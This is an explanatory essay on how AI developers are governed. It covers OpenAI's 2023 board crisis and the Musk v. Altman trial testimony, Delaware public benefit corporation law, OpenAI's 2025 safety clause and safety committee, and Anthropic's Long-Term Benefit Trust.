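Directors of a nonprofit owe duties of care and loyalty, as other directors do, but because a nonprofit has no stockholders, they owe those duties to the charity's purposes. OpenAI's purpose in 2023 was to build AGI that is safe and benefits all of humanity. In the invented case, a board with that purpose could count the $60bn that a six-month hold saves outsiders and disregard the $14bn it costs the owners. Fried and Reiter found no fiduciary duty that stopped OpenAI's directors from harming investors. Usually only a fellow director or the state's attorney general can sue a nonprofit's directors for breach of duty, so an investor who thought the directors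 had misread the mission would normally have had no claim.

### From dismissal to return

The board had six members in November 2023. Altman and Brockman were likely to vote together, so removing Altman required the votes of all four others. One of the four, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, later testified that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible until a run of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

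At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman and learned that he was no longer chief executive or a director. The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. It said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it had lost confidence in him. Brockman resigned in protest, though by one account the board had already removed him as a director.

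Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the announcement. It evidently had no veto over dismissing the chief executive, a right that many venture investors with far smaller stakes obtain. It publicly said it remained committed to OpenAI and to Murati while privately pressing the board to take Altman back.

By Saturday other investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, were doing the same. Thrive had been arranging to buy shares from OpenAI's employees at a price that reportedly valued the company at about $86bn. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, so many employees stood to lose money they had expected to receive soon.

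The directors also held brief talks that weekend about merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over the combined company. Sutskever remembered a call in which Dario and Daniela Amodei were keen but saw practical obstacles. He opposed the merger and thought the other directors were much more open to it.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the livestreaming site Twitch. The four directors told employees that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it, with colleagues, to lead a new AI research team.

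On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they intended to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

On Wednesday 22 November, the board gave in and agreed to reinstate Sam Altman as chief executive. Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined it. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

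| Director on 17 November | Other role | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Chief executive again, and a director from March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder and chair of the board | Off the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Off the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Former Facebook executive | Still a director |
| Tasha McCauley | Management scientist at RAND, a research institute | Off the board |
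| Helen Toner | AI researcher at Georgetown University | Off the board |

### Could the directors let the company die?

During those five days, the executives met the directors and told them that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accused them of violating their duties and said it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Sutskever later identified the speaker as Toner and remembered her saying it even more directly.

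Toner had the stronger legal argument. Her duty was to the charity's purpose, and the subsidiary was a means of pursuing it. If the directors had honestly concluded that the business was making AI more dangerous for humanity, they could have shut it down, much as a medical charity could close a hospital that was harming its patients. Investors had received written notice that they might lose their entire investment.

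Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which OpenAI's collapse would serve the mission, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no. By Monday the staff could move to Microsoft. If they had all done so, they would have carried on similar work in an ordinary company, where no charity's board could stop a release.

A rough calculation shows how much depended on the staff. Suppose a director put the chance of a severe accident at 3% with Altman in charge, 2% if OpenAI kept its staff under someone else, and 4% if the staff moved to Microsoft. If *p* is the chance that they move, dismissing Altman leaves a risk of

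2% × (1 − *p*) + 4% × *p*

That is below 3% only if *p* is less than a half. If the risk at Microsoft were 6%, *p* would have to be less than a quarter. These percentages are invented, but any director who wanted to make AI safer by removing Altman needed some idea of how the staff would react. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. After the letter, *p* was close to one, and on these figures a director who cared only about safety would have wanted Altman back.

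### Candour or safety?

The public statement on 17 November mentioned candour but not safety. Fuller accounts came later, many of them under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern in Altman's behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight.

McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also doubted that the nonprofit's board was meaningfully overseeing the business when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports one of her examples, that Altman hadn't told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT. According to McCauley, Altman had also misled another director into thinking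 she wanted Toner off the board, and directors worried about conflicts of interest he might not have disclosed.

The ChatGPT example involves both candour and safety, because a board that learns of a product after its launch has had no chance to ask beforehand whether it is safe. But McCauley complained about being left out, which doesn't show that the directors would have delayed ChatGPT's launch if Altman had told them.

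The evidence that bore most directly on safety was weak. Sutskever gave the three directors who didn't work at OpenAI a 52-page memo, which opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. One part accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Kwon thought of having a panel called the deployment safety board review GPT-4 Turbo, a model released that month.

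OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about this in October 2025, in a session published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He said he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, and he realised in hindsight that he hadn't known whether Altman supported or opposed it. His information had come from Murati, as had most or all of the memo's screenshots, and he hadn't checked it with Kwon. As far as he knew, no director had spoken to several of the other people the memo named as witnesses. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

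Murati's testimony partly addresses that weakness, because she described what she had seen. In a recording played to the jury, she said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he had sometimes deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She has since started a competing company, which gives her a reason to think badly of OpenAI. Sutskever also has a rival company, but he still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, so damaging Altman could have cost him money.

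According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Altman denied under cross-examination that he had created a "toxic culture of lying" and called himself honest and trustworthy. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the court he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour, and described the dismissal as "amateur city". Nadella had an obvious interest in a stable OpenAI, but the board had dismissed Altman for poor communication and should have been able to tell its largest investor what he had failed to communicate.

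Toner's own board seat was also under threat. In October 2023 she published a paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. Toner therefore had a personal reason to vote Altman out before he tried to remove her. That can't explain the votes of D'Angelo and McCauley, because there is no known threat to their seats.

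After the settlement, a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to a summary of the findings that OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They also found that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

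Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent, though he was too far removed to judge the investigation itself. Still, both had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back, so a finding that he should never have returned would have put them in a very awkward position.

The directors seem to have dismissed Altman mainly because they felt they couldn't believe what he told them, and safety was one reason that mattered to them. One director later said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, which fits both McCauley's testimony and the memo to staff. But the four directors didn't postpone a model or pause a training run, and they never publicly named a danger that removing Altman would avert. The dismissal is therefore only indirect evidence of what would happen to a board that ordered a safety delay.

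### Musk v. Altman

Musk's suit, filed in 2024, accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. He sought $150bn in damages for a charitable trust and an order undoing the for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026). The court allowed questions about Altman's dismissal even though Musk was not suing over it, which is why many of the people involved have now described it under oath.

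Musk presented himself to the jury as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. Altman answered that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, and had pushed early for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk owns a large part of a competing AI developer. OpenAI's lawyers said his donations came with no conditions and that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

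On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The cut-off dates for the three claims, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, all before Altman's dismissal.

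The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026), so nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI abandoned its charitable purpose. The verdict also leaves open whether the four directors were right about Altman.

Musk immediately said he would appeal, but he normally couldn't do so while his competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were undecided. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, so he could appeal those without waiting for the rest. As of August 2026 she had not granted the request and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). The judge had also appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

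### Why legal control wasn't enough

In a podcast interview that came up at the trial, Altman said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called that a governance failure of its own, according to California Insider. OpenAI's lawyer then had him clarify that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed the new board. Both descriptions are accurate, because the directors kept their legal authority throughout and used it to sign the settlement that ended their control.

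The board had authority over OpenAI's offices and property, including the models it had already trained, but it could not make anyone keep working there. If a mining company's staff resign, the owner still has the mine and can hire others to work it. OpenAI would have kept its trained models, but few people anywhere could have built the next one, and the company needed Microsoft's money to pay for the computing.

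Microsoft's offer made it much easier for employees to leave. An engineer who resigned alone on Friday night would have given up her colleagues and probably some of her shares to protest a decision she couldn't change. After Sunday's announcement, she could expect to keep working with the same people under the same leader. Once most of her colleagues had signed the letter, staying looked worse than leaving, because she would have been left at a nearly empty company with shares worth very little.

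Employees signed the letter for different reasons, so the 700 signatures don't show that 700 people thought the directors were wrong about Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Some others presumably signed out of loyalty to Altman, or to save the share sale. They all signed the same demands, and the board had no way to negotiate with each group separately.

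Investors helped to reverse the decision, although they had no vote and had each been told to think of their money as a donation. Such a warning protects directors if an investor complains about a loss, but it doesn't stop the investor from trying to avoid the loss by hiring the staff or refusing to fund the next model.

The result probably hurt the directors' own goals. Sutskever and Murati, whom the press counted among the more safety-minded leaders, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI may have ended up less safe.

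### What the board could have done differently

The board had a 52-page memo with screenshots and could have explained its decision, but it gave the public only one sentence about candour. An employee reading that sentence on Friday couldn't tell whether Altman had hidden a crime, a safety problem or a quarrel among executives. More detail might have persuaded some of the staff to wait.

But Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence, and Sutskever, who had compiled it, knew it better than anyone and still signed the letter. By Monday the staff were deciding whether OpenAI would survive the week, and proof that Altman had misled people would not have settled that question. To help, an explanation had to come before Microsoft made its offer on Sunday. Murati was the best person to give it because she was then running the company, but the directors apparently appointed her without making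 sure she would defend their decision in public.

They also had reasons for saying little. Detailed accusations would have exposed Murati as a source and might have led Altman to sue. Sutskever sent the memo in a disappearing email because he worried it would leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". The secrecy kept Altman from organising his defence before the vote, but it also kept the directors from learning how the executives, the staff and Microsoft would react.

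The four directors could have let more people in on their plans in stages. Before the vote, an outside lawyer could have interviewed Kwon and the others named in the memo, as WilmerHale did afterwards. That would have tested the claim about GPT-4 Turbo, which Sutskever could no longer vouch for two years later. Each interview would have increased the risk of a leak, but Altman could not have outvoted the four directors if he had found out, because they had a majority and the right to choose new directors. They could also have used that majority to add experienced members to the board first.

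Calling Nadella a day or two earlier would have been riskier. He might have warned Altman, or told the board that Microsoft would hire anyone who left. Either way, the directors would have lost the element of surprise, but in the second case they would have known before they voted that Altman's removal was unlikely to last. They could then have waited until the employees' share sale had closed, when fewer people had an immediate payment at stake, and found a permanent successor in the meantime.

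The board might have failed even with better preparation. Altman was popular with the staff, Microsoft could afford to hire all 770 of them, and no announcement would have changed that. But the directors didn't need everyone's support. If 400 people had declined to sign the letter, OpenAI could probably have kept running, and Microsoft would have been hiring only part of the company.

A narrower decision would have been easier to defend. The directors could have kept Altman and required that they approve every major release themselves, after seeing the safety review's results. That would have dealt with what happened over ChatGPT, and if Altman had then released a model without approval, they could have dismissed him for a reason every employee would understand. The serious drawback is that the directors already believed Altman had misled them, and they would still have depended on him for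 much of their information. They could have reduced that dependence by having the safety staff report to them directly.

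## Public benefit corporations and OpenAI's safety clause

In October 2025, two years after its board dismissed and reinstated Altman, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (PBC), the same corporate form as Anthropic. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. A PBC's directors can lawfully order an expensive safety delay, but the statute almost never requires them to. OpenAI's charter adds a stricter rule that bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests when they decide safety issues.

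### The three-way balance

Section 362 of the Delaware Code requires a public benefit corporation's charter to name a specific public benefit. Section 365, *Duties of directors* (2024), requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit.

The statute gives no weights, and Fried and Reiter found no court decision that does. On their reading, a board may give profit a third of the total weight, or only a fifth. In the invented case, the six-month hold costs the stockholders $14bn, after allowing for the lower risk to the company, and saves outsiders $60bn. If *w* is the weight a board puts on the stockholders' money and 1 − *w* the weight it puts on everyone else's, it should order the hold when

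60 × (1 − *w*) > 14 × *w*

A board would hold the model back if the weight it gave profit, *w*, were below about 81%. It would do so at a weight of one third, for example, but would release the model at 90%. Either decision would comply with the statute, because the board would have struck a balance.

Section 365 also protects both decisions. A director meets her duty if her decision was informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve of it. Directors of an ordinary corporation get similar deference under the business judgment rule, but they need a business reason for the delay. A PBC's directors can write in the minutes that the delay will cost the stockholders $14bn and that they are ordering it to protect the public. Even a director who got the balance badly wrong would owe no damages if she had no conflict of interest and the charter waived liability,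 as OpenAI's does.

### Who can sue over the balance

People outside the company can't use the statute to demand a delay, since directors owe no duty to anyone merely because of their interest in the public benefit. Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018) already contained this rule.

Section 367 of the Delaware Code, *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023), allows stockholders to sue over the balance only if they own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. In a listed company, shares worth $2m are enough if that is less than 2%. Stockholders in a private developer worth $500bn would therefore need $10bn of stock to sue, but only $2m once the company had listed. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading, $2m bought about 20,600 shares.

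Most of the stockholders who could sue do not want to force a delay, because it would cost them money. A fund with shares in every large company might gain from the delay, but it would still have to show that the directors who released the model were uninformed, had a conflict or decided irrationally. It would have a reasonable chance if the board never asked for the safety results, but almost none if the board read them, discussed the public's interests and chose to release the model anyway.

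### How xAI dropped its benefit status

A company can also stop being a PBC. Section 363 once required a special vote for such changes, as the headings in Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) show, and the holders of two-thirds of the shares had to agree. Delaware removed that requirement in 2020, and Section 363 in Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2023) covers nonprofit corporations instead. An ordinary majority of the votes is now enough unless the charter requires more.

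Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the public benefit corporation, and the company gave up the status within about a year. The change attracted little notice until August 2025, when CNBC reported that xAI had ended the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Nevada's law differs from Delaware's, so the case is weak evidence of how a Delaware court would treat such a change. But it suggests that the form lasts only as long as whoever controls the votes wants it to. At OpenAI, the Foundation must approve any change to the stated benefit, so neither the managers nor the investors could do what xAI did without the Foundation's consent.

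### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's original plan, announced in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with a minority stake and charitable work in health care, education and science. The PBC would have run the business alone, with no cap on investors' profits, a change that SoftBank had made a condition of new funding. But state attorneys general supervise charities, which gave authority over OpenAI's nonprofit to Kathleen Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it holds assets.

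That May, after talks with both offices, OpenAI (2025) told Bonta's office in a letter that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring that includes lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, replied that control was not enough. The old company's operating agreement put the mission above everything else, but directors of a normal PBC would only have to balance the mission against profit. The campaign pointed out that OpenAI could fix this in the new company's charter.

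The attorneys general secured that change only for safety and security issues. Bonta's office signed a memorandum with the nonprofit on 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General, 2025), and Jennings announced matching conditions the next day (Delaware News, 2025). Under the charter, directors deciding these issues "must solely consider the Mission", which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The charter also states that nobody breaches a duty or becomes liable by following this rule or helping others follow it.

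The charter's ban on balancing seems to conflict with section 365, which requires directors to balance. The drafters wrote that the directors were to follow the rule "having considered the appropriate balance", as if the weighing had already been done. The memorandum also refers to section 141(a), which allows a charter to change how a board governs. A stockholder could argue that neither that wording nor the reference to section 141(a) overrides section 365, and Delaware's courts have not yet settled the point.

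### Appointing and removing OpenAI's directors

The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, that gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them at any time. Other stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

The stakes below come from OpenAI's *Our structure* and are as of the close of the restructuring in October 2025. Shares sold since then would have diluted them. The last column excludes the Foundation's shares, following Fried and Reiter's reading of the charter, and assumes one vote per share.

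| Holder | Stake in OpenAI | Share of the removal vote |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | none |
| Microsoft | about 27% | about 36.5% |
| Staff and other investors | 47% | about 63.5% |

On these figures, Microsoft could block the removal of a director but would need the support of almost half of the other shares to remove one. Removal might achieve little, because the Foundation could immediately fill the seat with someone who held the same views. Fried and Reiter think the power is weak for this reason. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) treats it as a real threat to directors whom investors consider too committed to the mission, but appears to assume that the Foundation's shares count in the vote. If they do, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for removal.

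A majority of the PBC's directors must also be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides who qualifies. Altman is the only manager on it, but two directors who joined in July 2026 run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). A chief executive whose bank relies on OpenAI's models might not want to wait six months for the next model.

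### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the September 2024 resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

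Its chair, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the PBC, but he may attend all its board and committee meetings as an observer, and he receives the papers its directors get. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays.

The Foundation's board could reduce the committee's authority. It would have to tell California in advance, but the memorandum doesn't require California's consent. The board could also give up the Foundation's Class N shares, and with them the sole right to appoint directors. It must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a loss of the Class N rights, which would give the attorneys general time to go to court.

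### The invented case under the clause

If OpenAI's board faced the invented case, the directors would have to ignore the $20bn that the hold would cost stockholders. They would compare the $60bn that the hold would save outsiders with the public's loss from waiting six months for a better model. If they put that loss at $10bn, they should order the hold. But if they honestly believed that the model would speed up medical research, and that the delay would cost patients the equivalent of $80bn, release would better serve the mission.

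Directors can also consider money as a means to the mission. A director might argue that the lost $20bn would have paid for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. Both arguments concern OpenAI's ability to do good, rather than its stockholders' earnings. They may be sincere, and they resemble the reasoning that led OpenAI to take investors' money in 2019. But a board that accepted them every time would make the same decisions as a board that cared only about profit, and its minutes would still show that it had followed the clause.

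The Foundation would bear 26% of the stockholders' $14bn net loss, or about $3.6bn that it could otherwise give to charity. The PBC's directors are not allowed to count this loss, because the Foundation is a stockholder. The committee's members serve the Foundation and could perhaps argue that its grants are part of the mission, but $3.6bn is small beside the $60bn that the hold saves outsiders.

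The Foundation's warrant creates a less visible incentive. It gives the Foundation a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which requires growth of almost 17% a year. The warrant pays only if the company does extremely well and costs the Foundation nothing if the company does badly, so it rewards taking risks. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly.

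### Who decides that an issue is about safety

The published terms don't define "safety or security issue", but under the memorandum the phrase includes everything the committee's members do and decide as members. The committee can therefore bring a matter under the clause by acting on it. If the committee doesn't act, the PBC's directors must decide whether to apply the clause or the ordinary three-way balance.

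The clause is easy to apply to the release of a dangerous new model. It is harder to apply if the company wants to sell an existing model to the Pentagon, lobby against a law that would require more testing, or borrow $50bn that it can repay only by releasing models quickly. All three affect safety, yet a director could plausibly call any of them ordinary business and take profit into account. Not For Private Gain criticizes the clause for not expressly covering lobbying, and calls for OpenAI to publish the contract wording that sets the committee's powers.

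Fried and Reiter expect the clause to reach much further. They think so many AI projects raise safety issues that the directors will often be free, or even obliged, to ignore profit. The wording allows for both predictions because the directors decide what counts as a safety issue. They could apply the clause to almost any decision if they wanted to be cautious, or only to decisions that are undeniably about safety if they were in a hurry.

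### Two boards with nearly the same members

Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the PBC's board until September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Like Kolter, he attends the PBC's meetings as a non-voting observer. The memorandum required a second Foundation-only director within a year. Christiano's appointment appears to meet that requirement, although the memorandum's wording, "at least one current NFP director", might mean someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in 2025.

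The Foundation had 11 directors, counting the appointments announced by then. Nine of them made up the whole PBC board: Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. These nine owe their loyalty to the mission as Foundation directors, but as PBC directors they must also weigh stockholders' financial interests on issues other than safety.

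The two roles don't conflict when everyone agrees that an issue is about safety, but they can when the nine disagree with the two. If the PBC's directors have voted to release a model as ordinary business, and Kolter thinks it is unsafe, he needs the support of a majority of his committee. Every other member except Christiano has also attended the PBC's discussion as a director and may have voted for the release. If the company ignored the committee, the Foundation could sue it for breach of contract or replace its directors, but the same nine people would hold most of the votes on whether to do either.

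OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, since a Foundation board that never saw the business would depend entirely on what managers told it. Directors with both roles must take yearly training in their separate duties, but the trainers are outside lawyers and the chief compliance officer of the PBC, which the Foundation is supposed to oversee. Not For Private Gain warns that if these directors put the PBC first, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss them will be meaningless.

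### Who can enforce the clause

Stockholders have little reason to complain that OpenAI released a model too soon, and the charter protects the directors if they delay a release too long. The public has no right to sue under the PBC statute, which leaves the two attorneys general as the most likely outside enforcers.

California's agreement is with the nonprofit, not the PBC. If the PBC released a dangerous model to please investors, Bonta's most direct claim would be that the Foundation had broken its promises or its duties as a charity. He could argue, for example, that the committee failed to stop the release or that the Foundation kept directors who ignored the mission. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court would hear disputes over it.

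The attorneys general also have a right to information. Foundation directors must be available to meet California's staff twice a year, and the PBC's senior managers every quarter. But California can charge OpenAI for outside experts only when it reviews transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control, and releasing a model doesn't require that notice. Bonta's lawyers would have to find their own experts to challenge a committee that had looked at the test results and said it was satisfied, and a judge would probably hesitate to overrule the committee. A case would be much easier to bring if the directors had discussed the share price before a safety vote, or if the committee had never seen the results.

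### Critics on both sides

Some critics think OpenAI gave up too much. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years and removed every reference to safety. The directors must therefore consider only a mission whose main sentence doesn't mention safety. That omission may matter little in practice, because AI that caused a catastrophe would hardly benefit all of humanity. It matters more that the mission no longer comes first in every decision, as it did before 2025, and that the nonprofit is no longer set to govern AGI itself. Tyler Whitmer, one of the campaign's lawyers, called the end of that earlier arrangement a "poignant loss" in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, though he also considered the safety conditions a significant win compared with the 2024 plan.

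Not For Private Gain also makes a more practical complaint: it found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee oversee a company with thousands of employees. The committee's members are part-time directors. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Bonta has defended the settlement, predicting that "safety will be prioritized", according to Claims Journal (2026). OpenAI can also answer that the committee has used its power and that Christiano is an unusually well-qualified new member. But even an expert needs people to check the company's test results, because two part-time outsiders can't do much of that themselves.

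Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite danger, that the directors will do too much. They use the term "mission guardians" for people whom investors didn't choose and who can put a company's mission ahead of investors' returns. The earliest example they know of is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would protect the brand's "social mission" and choose their own successors. Any disputes stayed private for about two decades. Then in July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company's Israeli licensee would lose its licence. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever responded by giving the licensee what it needed to go on selling the ice cream indefinitely, which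 the directors had tried to prevent.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman and think the risk remains under the 2025 structure. They acknowledge that they have only two cases, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. Their argument is also partly about good judgment rather than the clause itself. A clause that never cost investors anything would serve no purpose, and they don't claim to know whether OpenAI's arrangement is good for society.

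Hershey and Novo Nordisk are successful listed companies controlled by a charitable trust and a foundation, which might reassure OpenAI's investors. But Fried and Reiter argue that the trust and the foundation need the companies' profits to pay for schooling and medical research, whereas OpenAI's Foundation may have to sacrifice profit to fulfil its mission. The Foundation also makes grants, however, and its stake was worth close to $200bn by September 2026, so its directors have a reason to protect OpenAI's value. This incentive should reassure investors, though Not For Private Gain raises it as a concern. The board's make-up so far also suggests that it will protect OpenAI's value. Most of its members come from business, and none of the nine who sit on both boards seems likely to think that OpenAI's destruction would serve the mission.

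### Before a listing

Vélez runs the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Vince runs the American bank BNY. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) links their appointment to OpenAI's board with a possible listing in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* reports that Vince will chair the audit committee, a role in which prospective investors would expect someone experienced.

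By early September 2026, OpenAI had not amended the PBC's charter, according to Not For Private Gain. A listing would not necessarily weaken the clause, because new stockholders would buy their shares subject to it, and OpenAI normally needs the Foundation's written approval to issue shares that vote on directors. Bankers might still ask for changes to make the shares easier to sell. The campaign wants OpenAI to confirm in its first yearly public report on its mission, which the attorneys general require, that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive a listing.

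A listing would also let far more people sue over the three-way balance, because owning $2m of shares would be enough. They couldn't use such a suit to punish directors for putting safety first on a safety issue. But a stockholder who objected to a six-month delay could argue that its real purpose was commercial, such as saving scarce computing power for another product, and that the directors should therefore have considered her financial interests.

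## Anthropic's trust and the investors' power to end it

The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the company it oversees, so it loses money when a safety delay lowers the share price. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar role, but its five trustees have no financial stake in the company. They choose most of Anthropic's directors. However, when Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it let a large majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, and it did not say how large that majority had to be.

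### The trustees and their one share

The trustees earn nothing from the trust's single Class T share and can't sell it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an AI-assisted rewrite of other outlets' reports.

A trustee who supported a six-month delay would lose no money by it, but the founders could. Daniela Amodei held about 241 million shares before the listing, including some options and share awards, according to Financial Express. At the first day's closing price those were worth roughly $23bn, so a 4% fall would cost her more than $900m. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but the fifth she could keep would still shrink by almost $190m.

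Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Under the terms the company announced in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the first five, left the trust in 2024 for a government job and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. KSL notes that the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Anthropic has since announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

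Those skills suit the trust's main job, judging whether someone would make a good director, but they are less suited to its other known power, approving certain releases. Anthropic needs the trustees' approval when it justifies a release partly on the ground that rivals' models are already as dangerous. To decide, the trustees need to understand the test results or know whom to ask.

### From one director to four

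Anthropic gave the trust power to choose directors in stages, which depended on the date and on how much money the company had raised. The trust could choose one of five directors at first and three of five from November 2024. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, published in July 2023, described it as remarkable that the founders were "ceding control of their corporate board".

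The trust took much longer to use that right. By the middle of 2025 it had chosen two directors, Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Dario and Daniela Amodei and Spark's partner held the other three seats. In 2026 the trust added Chris Liddell, a former official in President Trump's White House, and then, in April, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Directors chosen by the trust then held four of the seven seats.

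For about 17 months, then, the trust could have chosen most of the board but did not, perhaps because the trustees were looking for good candidates. The right to appoint a majority offers no protection until the trustees use it, and during those months the founders and an investor could still outvote the trust's directors.

### What the stockholders can undo

Anthropic explained in 2023 that the trust was an experiment and that stockholders needed a way to correct it if it went wrong. The majority required to do so would rise as the trust gained seats, because by then the company would have more experience with the trust and more would depend on it. Anthropic called this provision a "failsafe". Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch" and suggest it may be why Anthropic has so far avoided a crisis like OpenAI's.

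The provision can influence the trustees even if nobody uses it. A trustee who expects investors to abolish the trust after an expensive delay may prefer a shorter delay, or none. She would give up some safety now to keep her influence over later decisions. That may be sensible once, but the trust serves little purpose if she does it every time.

Stockholders can also take the milder step of enforcing the trust agreement against the trustees. The agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. John Morley, a law professor who helped design the trust, has written that the trustees must use their powers to make the company combine profit with its mission. Stockholders could therefore complain that trustees who ignored profit altogether had broken the agreement. That clause gives the public no equivalent right to complain if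 the trustees ignore the mission.

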